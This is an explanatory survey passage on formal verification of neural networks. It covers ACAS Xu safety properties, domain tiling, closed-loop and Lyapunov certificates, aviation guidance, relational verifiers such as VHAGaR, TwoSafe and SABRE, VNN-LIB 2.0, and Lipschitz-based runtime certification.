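In five dimensions, 50 flat cuts make at most 2,369,936 regions. Each of the six layers can divide every existing region into up to that many pieces, so one network can have at most about 1.8 × 10^38 regions. If verifiers had to visit anywhere near that many, verification would be infeasible.

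The *Reluplex* paper defined ten safety properties for these networks. The competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 queries. The first verification attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186. Most queries took about 0.3 to 5 seconds, and a few took 10 to 25. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built one of the three tools, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool.

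These proofs don't cover the whole domain, because each property concerns a particular range of situations. The first two properties apply when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. These conditions hold in 0.02% of the domain. The first property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit, and all 45 networks satisfy it. The second requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the least favoured advisory. It fails on 39 of the 45 networks and accounts for most of the 47 counterexamples in the benchmark.

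Some early methods worked by visiting linear regions. The method in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) moves from one region to the next and solves linear programs inside each. It needs to visit only the regions that overlap the bounded set specified by a property.

### Tiling the ACAS Xu domain

The MathWorks example attempts to cover the whole input domain for one of the 45 networks. It divides each of the five input ranges into 12 pieces, which gives 12^5 = 248,832 boxes. Each box spans about 5,063 feet of distance, 30° in each of the two angles, and 92 and 100 feet per second in the two speeds. The software tries to prove that the advisory is the same throughout each box.

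The method succeeded on 88,334 boxes, or 35.5% of the domain, in 16.1 seconds. The other 160,498 remained unproven. Some of these must contain a boundary between two advisories, while others probably failed only because the bounds were loose, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. Every proven box has the advisory "clear of conflict", so the tiling proved nothing about the inputs where this network outputs a turn advisory, which matter most for avoiding a collision.

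A finer grid would leave a smaller share unproven. Cutting each range into 24 pieces instead of 12 gives 32 times as many boxes, and at the same speed the run would take about nine minutes. Some boxes will contain a boundary between advisories at any resolution, but their share should fall by roughly half each time the number of pieces per range doubles. Five inputs are easily manageable, but with ten, even 12 pieces per range would produce 62 billion boxes and take 46 days at that speed.

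The tiling also does not bound how much the scores can differ between two nearby inputs in neighbouring boxes. Bounding the difference for all pairs of close inputs takes 32 overlapping tilings and 480.7 seconds in the example.

ACAS Xu has an advantage over image classification because its lookup table gives an intended advisory throughout the domain, while no such table exists for photographs. A verifier can therefore check the networks against the table as well as for consistency. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) mentions earlier work that checked whether the compressed networks preserve the table's advisories using reachability analysis, which computes all the outputs a network can produce on a region.

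### Domains with finitely many inputs

Rounding offers another way to cover the ACAS Xu domain. The 2021 paper on input quantization adds a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to a grid chosen to keep the grid points of the original table. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, and running it on all of them shows whether it satisfies any property that concerns one input at a time. Checking another such property takes hardly any extra time because the outputs are already known. The guarantee applies to the network with the rounding layer, so the aircraft has to use that version.

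The original table has millions of entries, few enough to run a small network on every one. The set of possible images in MNIST's format is also finite, but with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel, it contains 256^784, or about 10^1888, images.

Exact compilation can sometimes cover a finite domain without listing its members. It turns a binary network, whose inputs and neurons take only two values, into a decision diagram. This is a flowchart that branches on one input variable at a time and ends in the network's output. Different members of the domain can share most of their path, so the diagram can be much smaller than the domain.

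Suppose a binary neuron has 784 inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when at least half of them are 1. A table of every possible combination of inputs would have 2^784 rows, or about 10^236. A decision diagram can be much smaller because, after reading some of the inputs, it only has to keep track of how many were 1. It needs at most one question for each pair of position and count, which makes 784 × 785/2 = 307,720 questions. One pass through the diagram then counts exactly how many combinations switch the neuron on.

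The difficulty comes from combining neurons, because the diagram for a whole network must track many counts at once and its size can multiply with every neuron. Compilation therefore moves the computation from answering questions to building the diagram. It is practical for small networks and for larger ones with enough structure to keep the diagram compact, but the hardness results rule out a method that quickly builds a compact diagram for every network.

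### A safe network and a safe aircraft

A proof about a network relates its inputs to its outputs at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Together, the network and the system it controls form a closed loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines safety for such a loop using its reachable states, which are all the states the system can reach at some time t from a permitted set of starting states. The loop is safe up to time T if no state reachable by then is unsafe.

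Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on ACAS Xu checks properties of the networks alone, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. Their method divides the possible states into cells and works backwards from collisions to find the cells that can lead to one. They made the system's task easier by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and turns ideally, and the intruder flies straight. They still found the system unsafe. A network can therefore satisfy properties about single advisories and still be part of an unsafe control loop.

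Proofs about the network can still help verify a larger system that contains it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports safety proofs for 177 regions of the ACAS Xu domain. In 125 of them, the proof rules out every wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it rules out only particular wrong advisories. The paper proposes treating each proof as a contract that if the input lies in the region, the advisory is acceptable. Standard tools for checking larger systems can then use the contracts in place of the network, but only within the 177 regions.

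### Lyapunov functions and safety certificates

Some closed-loop guarantees need only a check of a single time step, provided that the check covers every state in a region. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If π is the controller and F gives the next state, the main condition is

V(F(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every state x in the region other than the target.

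If V falls at every step, the system can't drift away from the target and, under suitable conditions on the region, must eventually approach it. Proving that V falls at each step therefore covers flights of any length. But the proof must hold at every state, so checking a sample of seeds is not enough.

The competition's LSNC benchmark applies this to a drone moving in two dimensions. The proposers replaced the equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so that the whole loop is one ReLU network. Each query covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, while no other tool solved more than nine. Of the answers, 68 are proofs, but the rings are random, so the proofs may not cover the whole region. They also apply only to the approximate motion, so a guarantee for a real drone would need a bound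 on the approximation error.

The networks in the Cersyve benchmark are safety certificates, which mark a set of states as safe, and their queries cover whole state spaces. The verifier has to prove that every marked state respects the safety constraints and that the controller always leads from one marked state to another, so the query includes the controller and a model of the system's motion. The six proofs in the competition cover the whole input domain. They also apply to the closed loop, but only as far as the model of the motion is accurate.

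### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators call the conditions under which a system is specified to operate its operational design domain (ODD). MathWorks equates the ODD of the ACAS Xu networks with the box of five input ranges. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the European and US aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, ask in their first guidance documents for evidence that a model is stable and robust across the entire ODD, including its edge and corner cases. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) interprets the European guidelines as requiring proof that no critical gaps exist, and adds that there is no standard method for providing it.

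EASA's own 2026 summary is worded less demandingly. It calls for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, and the means it lists include robustness testing and performance monitoring. None of the listed means requires a mathematical proof for every input.

EASA is still preparing the rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the different areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

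Much of the discussion of ODD coverage concerns data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides coverage into completeness (whether the data include all combinations of conditions) and representativeness (whether they follow the expected distribution). A dataset with one example in each of the 248,832 ACAS Xu boxes would be complete at that resolution. But those examples would still be seeds, so testing a network on them would not guarantee anything about the other inputs in each box.

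Even for this weaker kind of coverage, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. An ODD with 20 parameters and five intervals for each has 95 trillion combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* proposes to group the parameters, use the dependencies between them, exclude physically impossible combinations and choose the intervals according to how critical they are. If the 20 parameters fell into four independent groups of five, checking each group separately would take 12,500 combinations. If the groups do interact, these checks could miss a dangerous combination, so somebody has to justify the grouping.

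*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the system's operation into requirements for a network. This step is short for a network that takes five sensor readings, because the operating conditions are its inputs. For a network that takes camera images, an operational design domain (ODD) might specify the weather, the altitude and the time of day, and a verifier would need to know which images those conditions can produce.

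## How do verifiers compare all pairs of nearby inputs?

If a verifier can prove that a network treats nearby inputs consistently throughout its domain, nobody has to specify which camera images are realistic. The proof must cover every pair of inputs within ε of each other, so most verifiers analyse two copies of the network at once. How much they can prove depends largely on how well they track the relation between the copies.

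### Why two separate bounds are too loose

The toy network from the first section takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If neither input changes by more than 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. Suppose a verifier tries to prove this by bounding each copy of the network on its own. Each copy's output ranges from 0 to 2, so the verifier can conclude only that the two outputs differ by at most 2, which is ten times the true maximum. Tighter bounds on the individual copies can't help, because the range from 0 to 2 is already exact. Reducing ε to 0.001 still gives a bound of 2, because the calculation never uses the fact that the two inputs are close.

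The alternative is to pass the difference between the copies through the network, layer by layer. Affine steps are easy, because the added constants cancel and the weights apply to the difference directly. At a ReLU, suppose the two copies receive the values a and b, and let d = a − b. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the difference that comes out lies somewhere between 0 and d. If d can range from l < 0 to u > 0, two straight lines enclose all the possibilities:

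l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

On the toy network, let t₁ and t₂ be the differences in the two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The first ReLU is always on, so it passes on t₁ + t₂ unchanged. The second receives d = t₁ − t₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the two lines give 0.5d ± 0.1. The outputs therefore differ by

1.5t₁ + 0.5t₂ ± 0.1,

which is at most 0.3. This is still half as large again as the true maximum, but it is much better than 2, and it shrinks along with ε. At ε = 0.001 the same calculation gives 0.003.

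In 2022, Wang, Huang and Zhu used these two lines in interleaving twin-network encoding, which places two copies of the network side by side and links each neuron to its twin. RaVeN, a 2024 verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, uses the same lines and tightens them with information about each copy. For example, if a ReLU is off in both copies, the difference between its two outputs is exactly 0. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as over-approximations, so they may fail to prove a true bound, as happened here with 0.2.

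### VHAGaR searches for the most confident failure

The verifier VHAGaR, by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, uses an exact encoding instead. It works with the asymmetric condition, in which every input that the network classifies with a margin of at least δ must keep its class under a given perturbation. For each class, VHAGaR computes the smallest δ that satisfies this condition.

Standard solvers can't search for that δ directly, because each candidate value must satisfy a condition over infinitely many inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen instead look for the highest margin among inputs that the perturbation can push out of their class, since any threshold above that margin is safe.

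Verifiers write the comparison as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU needs one of these variables in each of the two copies of the network to record whether it is on, so there are twice as many as in a query about one seed. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the largest margin an attack can achieve. Each successful attack it finds raises the lower bound, and each proof that no attack exists above some margin lowers the upper bound. The user can stop the solver at any time. The network is then provably robust for margins above the upper bound and provably not robust for margins below the lower bound, while margins in between remain undecided.

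VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways. The first is to look for dependencies between the two copies of the network. In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's example, the perturbation blackens one corner pixel of a 16-pixel image. Three of the four ReLUs in the first layer don't take that pixel as input, so they have the same values in both copies, and their 0-or-1 variables can be merged in pairs. VHAGaR finds further dependencies by computing the smallest and largest possible difference between a neuron and its twin in the other copy. If both are zero, the two neurons are always equal. If the smallest is at least zero, one neuron's value can never fall below the other's, which also rules out some combinations of their 0-or-1 variables.

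This probably helps most with perturbations that leave much of the image unchanged. If every pixel may change by up to ε, no pixel has to be the same in both copies, so the solver starts with far fewer equalities.

The other shortcut is an attack that varies both the input and the perturbation, whereas an ordinary attack keeps the input fixed. VHAGaR starts the attack from dataset images and random inputs with a range of margins. It then tries to raise the margin of the unperturbed input while pushing the perturbed one into another class. The largest margin among the successful attacks gives the solver a lower bound, so it can skip every input with a smaller margin. If most of the successful attacks share the same on-off setting for a ReLU, the solver tries that setting first.

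For a convolutional MNIST network with 540 neurons and a perturbation that blackens part of the image, the basic program still had a wide gap between its bounds after ten minutes. With both shortcuts, the bounds met within 72 seconds.

Across several classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), VHAGaR's average gap after three hours was 1.9. The average was 154.7 for Marabou, a general-purpose verifier that succeeded *Reluplex*. VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast as Marabou and 78.6 times as fast as its own program without the shortcuts.

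In one test, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen asked how confident an MNIST network can be that an image shows a 2 and still change its answer to 3 when a 3 × 3 square in the centre turns black. VHAGaR found the exact confidence threshold within the three hours, while Marabou still had a gap of 86.6. The result covers every possible image in the format, including noise, but only for one perturbation and one of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in a ten-class network.

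A gap of 1.9 measures how precisely VHAGaR computes the threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to be useful. Margins have no fixed scale, so even an exact threshold could be higher than the margin of every real image.

In a comparison relevant to seed-based checks, a sampling baseline looked for failures only among the images of a dataset. VHAGaR's lower bound was 9.2 times as high on average, so it found failures at confidence levels where the dataset alone would have made the network look safe. Some of these extra failures may involve meaningless images, since VHAGaR searches the whole input domain.

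### The 2024 verifier for confidence thresholds

Confidence thresholds are harder for solvers to handle than margins because softmax isn't piecewise linear. The 2024 verifier by Athavale and colleagues approximates softmax with a piecewise linear function, joins two copies of the network into one, and passes the result to the solver Marabou.

The approximation error grows with the number of classes. With five classes it can reach 0.40, so the verifier may compute a confidence of 90% for an input whose true confidence is 50%. A "safe" verdict is still valid, but many of the counterexamples are spurious because the network isn't confident on them. The 2024 evaluation covered only networks with up to 15 ReLUs.

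The same group's 2026 verifier, TwoSafe, replaces the complete solver with zonotopes. It builds on VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues that checks whether two versions of a network, such as an original and a compressed copy, agree when given the same inputs. VeryDiff tracks three zonotopes, one for each network and one for the difference between them.

The toy network shows why the third zonotope is useful. When both copies get the same input from the square, the second ReLU is unstable, so each copy's zonotope gets its own error symbol with a coefficient of 0.25. Subtracting one zonotope from the other leaves 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₄, so the outputs appear to differ by up to 0.5, although they are equal. The difference zonotope avoids this error because it is 0 before the ReLU and therefore also 0 after it.

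### How TwoSafe encodes a pair of inputs

VeryDiff can start from a difference of zero because both networks receive the same input. TwoSafe needs a starting shape that contains exactly the pairs x and y in the domain with |x − y| ≤ ε. Athavale and colleagues work through several simple attempts that fail. The table shows these attempts for one input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1. Each symbol e ranges from −1 to 1.

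| Encoding | x | y | x − y | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same term for both | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.1e₂ | unsound: x and y are always equal |
| Separate terms | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ | loose: differences up to 1 |
| Separate terms and separate difference | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.1e₃ | loose in later layers |
| Same term plus a shift | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.1e₂ | −0.1e₂ | loose: y runs from −0.1 to 1.1 |
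| Smaller term plus a shift | 0.5 + 0.4e₁ | 0.5 + 0.4e₁ + 0.1e₂ | −0.1e₂ | unsound: x runs only from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| TwoSafe | 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ | 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃ | 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃ | none |

Using the same term for both inputs is the most dangerous mistake. The difference column appears to allow changes of up to 0.1, but x and y have identical formulas, so the analysis covers only pairs of equal inputs. A verifier could then report a network as robust without checking x = 0 and y = 0.1.

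Completely separate terms cover all the necessary pairs, but also pairs such as 0 and 1. The verifier could add the limit of 0.1 again at the end, but by then the extra pairs would have made the bounds loose in every layer. If the difference instead gets its own symbol, its range is correct, but nothing connects it to x or y. That matters because the rules for ReLUs combine these quantities. For example, they may need a range for (x − y) − 0.5x. With the unconnected difference, this is

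−0.25 − 0.25e₁ + 0.1e₃, which lies in [−0.6, 0.1].

Adding a shift to y keeps the inputs close together, but it lets y leave the domain. The verifier could then fail to prove robustness because of an input that can't occur, such as −0.1. Shrinking the common term to 0.4 keeps y inside the domain, but x no longer reaches values near 0 or 1.

TwoSafe splits the permitted difference equally between the two inputs. The shared term 0.45e₁ moves both inputs together, and each can then move by another 0.05 on its own. Each input ranges over exactly [0, 1], because 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and the two can differ by at most 0.1. For example, e₁ = −1 puts the shared part at 0.05, then e₂ = −1 moves x down to 0 and e₃ = 1 moves y up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that, in general, the encoding contains every permitted pair and no others.

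The link between the terms also makes later steps more precise. For the same combination as before, TwoSafe gets

−0.25 − 0.225e₁ + 0.025e₂ − 0.05e₃, which lies in [−0.55, 0.05].

The range is 0.6 wide instead of 0.7. This improvement is small, but a verifier needs such a range at every unstable ReLU, and the errors add up.

After the last layer, TwoSafe uses a linear program to check, for every ordered pair of different classes, whether the first copy could confidently output one class while the second confidently outputs the other. If this is impossible for every pair, the network is robust. To avoid softmax, TwoSafe requires a margin of ln(τ/(1 − τ)) over every other class, about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. Every input with a confidence above τ has at least this margin, so the proof covers them all. With more than two classes, some less confident inputs also have this margin, so TwoSafe has to prove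 robustness for them too.

If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem by halving the range of a symbol. Splitting e₁ in the example gives one subproblem where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 and another where both lie between 0.45 and 1. These ranges overlap by ε, so every permitted pair is in at least one subproblem. Cutting the domain itself at 0.5 would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52, because neither half contains both inputs.

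### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, allowing up to two hours per query. One network predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, one classifies particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, one belongs to ACAS Xu, and one recognises what people are doing from wearable sensors. The symmetric version of the property requires the network to be confident on both inputs, while the asymmetric version requires confidence on only one.

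| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε as a share of the input range | Asymmetric version proved at τ = | Symmetric version proved at τ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.1% | 0.9, 0.99 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.1% | 0.7, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.99 |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.05% | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 |
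| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.9, 0.99 |

The 2024 verifier could handle only the smallest of these networks. On the particle network it either reported spurious counterexamples or ran out of time, and on the activity network it ran out of memory on every query.

The strongest result is for the activity network. At ε = 0.01, which is 0.5% of each sensor's range, TwoSafe took 2.5 seconds to prove the asymmetric version for τ = 0.99. This means that whenever the network classifies an input in the 561-dimensional domain with more than 99% confidence, no change within ε can alter its class. TwoSafe needed no splits for any of the properties it proved on this network, so a single pass covered a domain too large to tile with boxes. The network's training penalised large weights, which may have helped, since Athavale and colleagues note that such training has made other verification problems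 easier.

But a change of 0.5% of the range is small, roughly one brightness step in a photograph. At a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe took about 11 seconds to find a pair of inputs that violates the symmetric version. The pair also violates the asymmetric version, because the network is confident on both inputs. This resolves the asymmetric query at 0.6, on which TwoSafe had run out of memory. The symmetric version remains unresolved at 0.7 and 0.8, and the asymmetric version from 0.7 to 0.9.

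Across both versions, TwoSafe proved 27 of 40 queries, found a counterexample to one and left 12 unresolved. The counterexample also settles one of those 12. Most of the unresolved queries have low thresholds, which cover more inputs near the decision boundaries. The only guarantee with an ε above 0.5% of the range is for the network with seven ReLUs.

The "global" ACAS Xu result covers only the input region of the first two safety properties, which is 0.02% of the networks' full domain. Within that region, ε corresponds to about 60 feet of distance and 0.36° in each angle. The proofs for the symmetric version took between 146 and 6,914 seconds, and the slowest needed 168,798 splits. The guarantee may also apply to no inputs, since Athavale and colleagues found none above the threshold on this network.

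For the other three networks, it is unclear how often realistic inputs exceed the threshold. None of the four networks takes images as input.

### Splitting on the difference between twin neurons

Fukuda and colleagues return to bounded output change, the condition that each score changes by at most δ when the input changes by at most ε. Their verifier, SABRE, first runs RaVeN. If RaVeN's bounds are too loose, SABRE uses branch and bound, splitting on which of two twin neurons receives the larger value rather than on whether a ReLU is on or off.

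One such split is enough to finish the proof for the toy network. The two lines around the second ReLU gave a bound of 0.3, but the true maximum is 0.2. If d = t₁ − t₂ is at least 0, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, so the difference between the outputs lies between t₁ + t₂ and 2t₁. Both are between −0.2 and 0.2. The case where d is at most 0 works the same way, so the bound of 0.2 holds for every pair of nearby inputs in the square.

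Splitting on whether the second ReLU is on in one of the copies doesn't achieve this. In both cases, the linear constraints still allow a difference of −0.3, because the ReLU in the other copy remains unstable and the linear bounds on the difference haven't changed. Fukuda and colleagues give a similar example, in which a conventional split reduces the range of the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15] and a split on the difference reduces it to [−0.067, 0.15].

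SABRE is still incomplete, so it may fail to prove some true properties however long it runs. Even after it has fixed the sign of every difference, each ReLU can pass on anything from none of the difference to all of it, and SABRE doesn't fix the states of individual ReLUs.

SABRE decides where to split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the final bound. It gets these estimates from the dual of its linear program, a second program whose value also bounds the output difference and can be broken down into one contribution per neuron. In tests by Fukuda and colleagues, SABRE solved 204 problems beyond those RaVeN had already solved when it used the estimates, and 116 when it chose at random.

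The full test had 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest image problems. The table's last column gives the better result of two variants that split on individual neurons.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Unsolved | Added by individual splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 | 12 |
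| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE added more than either variant with individual splits on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, where the result depended on ε. At ε = 1/256, SABRE added 5 problems and the individual splits added 16. At ε = 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the individual splits added 4. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on the differences helps little when they are small. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, so each split removes only a small part of the error.

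Another experiment varied how many of the input values could change. Of 45 problems, SABRE solved 41 when an eighth of the values could change and 24 when all of them could. The average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068. The individual splits did almost as well as SABRE when an eighth of the values could change, solving up to 40 problems, but solved at most 17 when all of them could.

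The networks in this test are much larger than TwoSafe's, but for images the region that SABRE checks is much smaller. In each image problem, both inputs must lie in a box around a seed. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the box has a radius between 2/256 and 12/256, and ε is between 1/256 and 3/256. These proofs extend seed-based verification to all pairs of nearby inputs in the box, including pairs that don't contain the seed, but they don't cover the rest of the domain.

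The ACAS Xu problems take their regions from the original benchmark instead of using seeds, and their ε is 0.1, a hundred times as large as in TwoSafe's experiment. But the property is also different. It limits how much the scores can change, which guarantees the same class only where the top score leads by more than 2δ. The strength of each proof therefore depends on δ and on the size of that lead across the region.

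VHAGaR, TwoSafe and SABRE prove different properties on different regions, so they can't be ranked by the size of the networks they handle. For images, VHAGaR covers the most because it considers every image in the domain, but its result is a threshold that real images may not reach.

### A common format for two-copy queries

Before 2026, the field's standard query language, VNN-LIB 1.0, couldn't express any of these properties directly, because a query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two runs, researchers had to merge two copies of the network into one large file, much as in the conversion by Boetius and Leue. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the verifier can't share bounds between the copies, because the merged file doesn't identify them as copies. They also object that the merged network is not the one people will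 use.

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and mark one as "equal-to" another, meaning that both refer to the same file. A verifier can then reuse its results for one copy when it analyzes the other. Roy and colleagues expect large savings from this, but their paper covers the language's design and doesn't measure them.

A query for the toy network would declare the network and an identical copy, each with its own input and output. It would require all input values to lie between 0 and 1, the two inputs to differ by at most 0.1, and the two outputs to differ by more than 0.2. These requirements describe a counterexample, so the property holds if the verifier proves that no pair of inputs meets them all.

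The language also lets a verifier compare the old and new versions of a network, such as when a developer retrains it or stores its weights with less precision. Marking the two versions as "isomorphic-to" each other means that they have the same structure but possibly different weights. VeryDiff was built for this kind of comparison.

Some of the properties in this section can't be written directly in the query language. It has addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, but no exponentials, so a query can't contain softmax. Whoever writes the query has to replace a confidence threshold with a margin, as TwoSafe does, and then check whether the network is confident enough on both inputs of a counterexample for it to count. A query also has a yes-or-no answer, while VHAGaR looks for the smallest safe threshold. A verifier could approach that threshold by answering a series of queries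 with different values of δ.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also requires every query to state its number type. If a query declares its values as "real", a verifier may ignore rounding, and its proof applies to an idealised network. Otherwise, the query refers to the floating-point arithmetic that the network uses. Rounding could matter more when the permitted change is very small, as in most of TwoSafe's proofs.

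The 2026 competition was the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track was available in this version and that a few in the extended track were available only in it. The tools could read most of these files and used the old format when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers want to use only the new version in 2027. But there is still no common set of test problems for global robustness. Athavale and colleagues found none and had to assemble their own from networks that earlier papers had used for other purposes.

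## Can each input be certified when it arrives?

A system doesn't need a proof about every possible input if it can check each input it receives. When an input arrives, the system treats it as the seed and computes a certificate, which is a radius within which the prediction provably can't change. If the radius is large enough, the system uses the answer. If the radius is too small, the system has to either abstain, for example by asking a person, or accept the risk.

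A certificate for the received input also protects against earlier tampering. Suppose an attacker changes an input by at most ε before the system sees it. If the altered input has a certified radius of at least ε, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the attack didn't change the predicted class.

### Running a verifier at deployment

The most direct approach is to run an ordinary verifier on each new input. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. A verifier only checks whether the network is robust at a given radius, so they used binary search to find the largest provable radius. After trying 0.128, for example, they would try 0.192 if the proof succeeded or 0.064 if it failed.

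On a network with only 100 neurons, a complete verifier took 11 seconds per query. Finding the radius to within 0.001 takes eight or nine queries, or about a minute and a half per image. An incomplete verifier took less than a second per query. It sometimes proved nothing, but otherwise its radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones.

Liu and colleagues then used the radius to decide which answers to trust. On a convolutional MNIST network with 98.6% accuracy, they rejected every input with a proved radius below 0.01. This removed 75% of the misclassified test images and at least 95% of the adversarial examples from each attack they tried, but only 3% of the correctly classified images. They tested 100 images of each kind.

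No theorem guarantees these rejection rates. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the decision boundary, where the radius is tiny. An attack that goes further into the wrong class can produce examples with larger radii. On a CIFAR-10 network with 73.7% accuracy, the examples from one fast attack had almost the same radii as correctly classified images. The proof covers only attackers who change each pixel by at most 0.01.

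### A radius from a single run

Certification takes much less computation when a Lipschitz constant is known. If the network's scores have Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, moving the input by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most L·r.

The class can change only if another score catches up with the top one. If the top score leads by a margin of 1, the shortest way to close the gap is for the top score to fall by 0.5 while the runner-up rises by 0.5. This moves the list of scores by √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 1/√2, or about 0.707. A margin of m requires a move of m/√2, so the prediction can't change within

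certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

With a margin of 1, the radius is 0.707 for L = 1 and 0.014 for L = 50. The system gets the margin from the same run of the network that produces its answer. L is the same for every input, so a developer can compute it in advance.

The toy network from the first section has one output instead of several scores, so the √2 drops out. The radius is the distance between the output and the threshold of 1.3, divided by the network's constant, L = 2. At (0.5, 0.25), the output is 1.0 and the radius is 0.15, which is exact because (0.65, 0.25) lies on the boundary. At (0.25, 0.5), the output is 0.75 and the radius is 0.275, although the nearest boundary point is about 0.39 away. The radius is smaller than it needs to be because L is the steepest slope anywhere, and the network is less steep near this input.

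Computing L exactly is hard, but an upper bound is enough for a valid certificate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Both layers of the toy network have a constant of √2, so the product is 2. In deep networks the product is usually much too large. For example, ten layers with a constant of 1.48 each give a bound of about 50.

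Ordinary training does not keep L small, so a large margin alone does not indicate robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard network classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

Unlike a confidence threshold, this certificate doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing the scores by ten also divides L by ten, so the radius stays the same.

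### Layers that don't stretch distances

To keep L at 1, designers build every layer with a constant of at most 1. An affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect, have a spectral norm of exactly 1. They also preserve all distances, whereas a layer that shrinks distances shrinks the margins too, while the bound on L stays at 1.

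Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get such matrices. The first adds a training penalty that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, but the result is only nearly orthogonal, so the constant isn't guaranteed. The second lets training adjust free parameters and uses a fixed formula to convert them into a permitted matrix. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. If θ is 2 × 2, the result is a rotation whose angle is the difference between θ's two off-diagonal entries. The third starts with an orthogonal matrix and changes the training step so that each update produces another orthogonal matrix.

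ReLU also has a constant of 1, but it can reduce the distance between two inputs by turning negative values into zero. Many designs therefore use activation functions that lose less information, such as ones that sort small groups of values.

A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins, so training has to reward a margin above √2·ε for the correct class, where ε is the radius the developer wants to certify.

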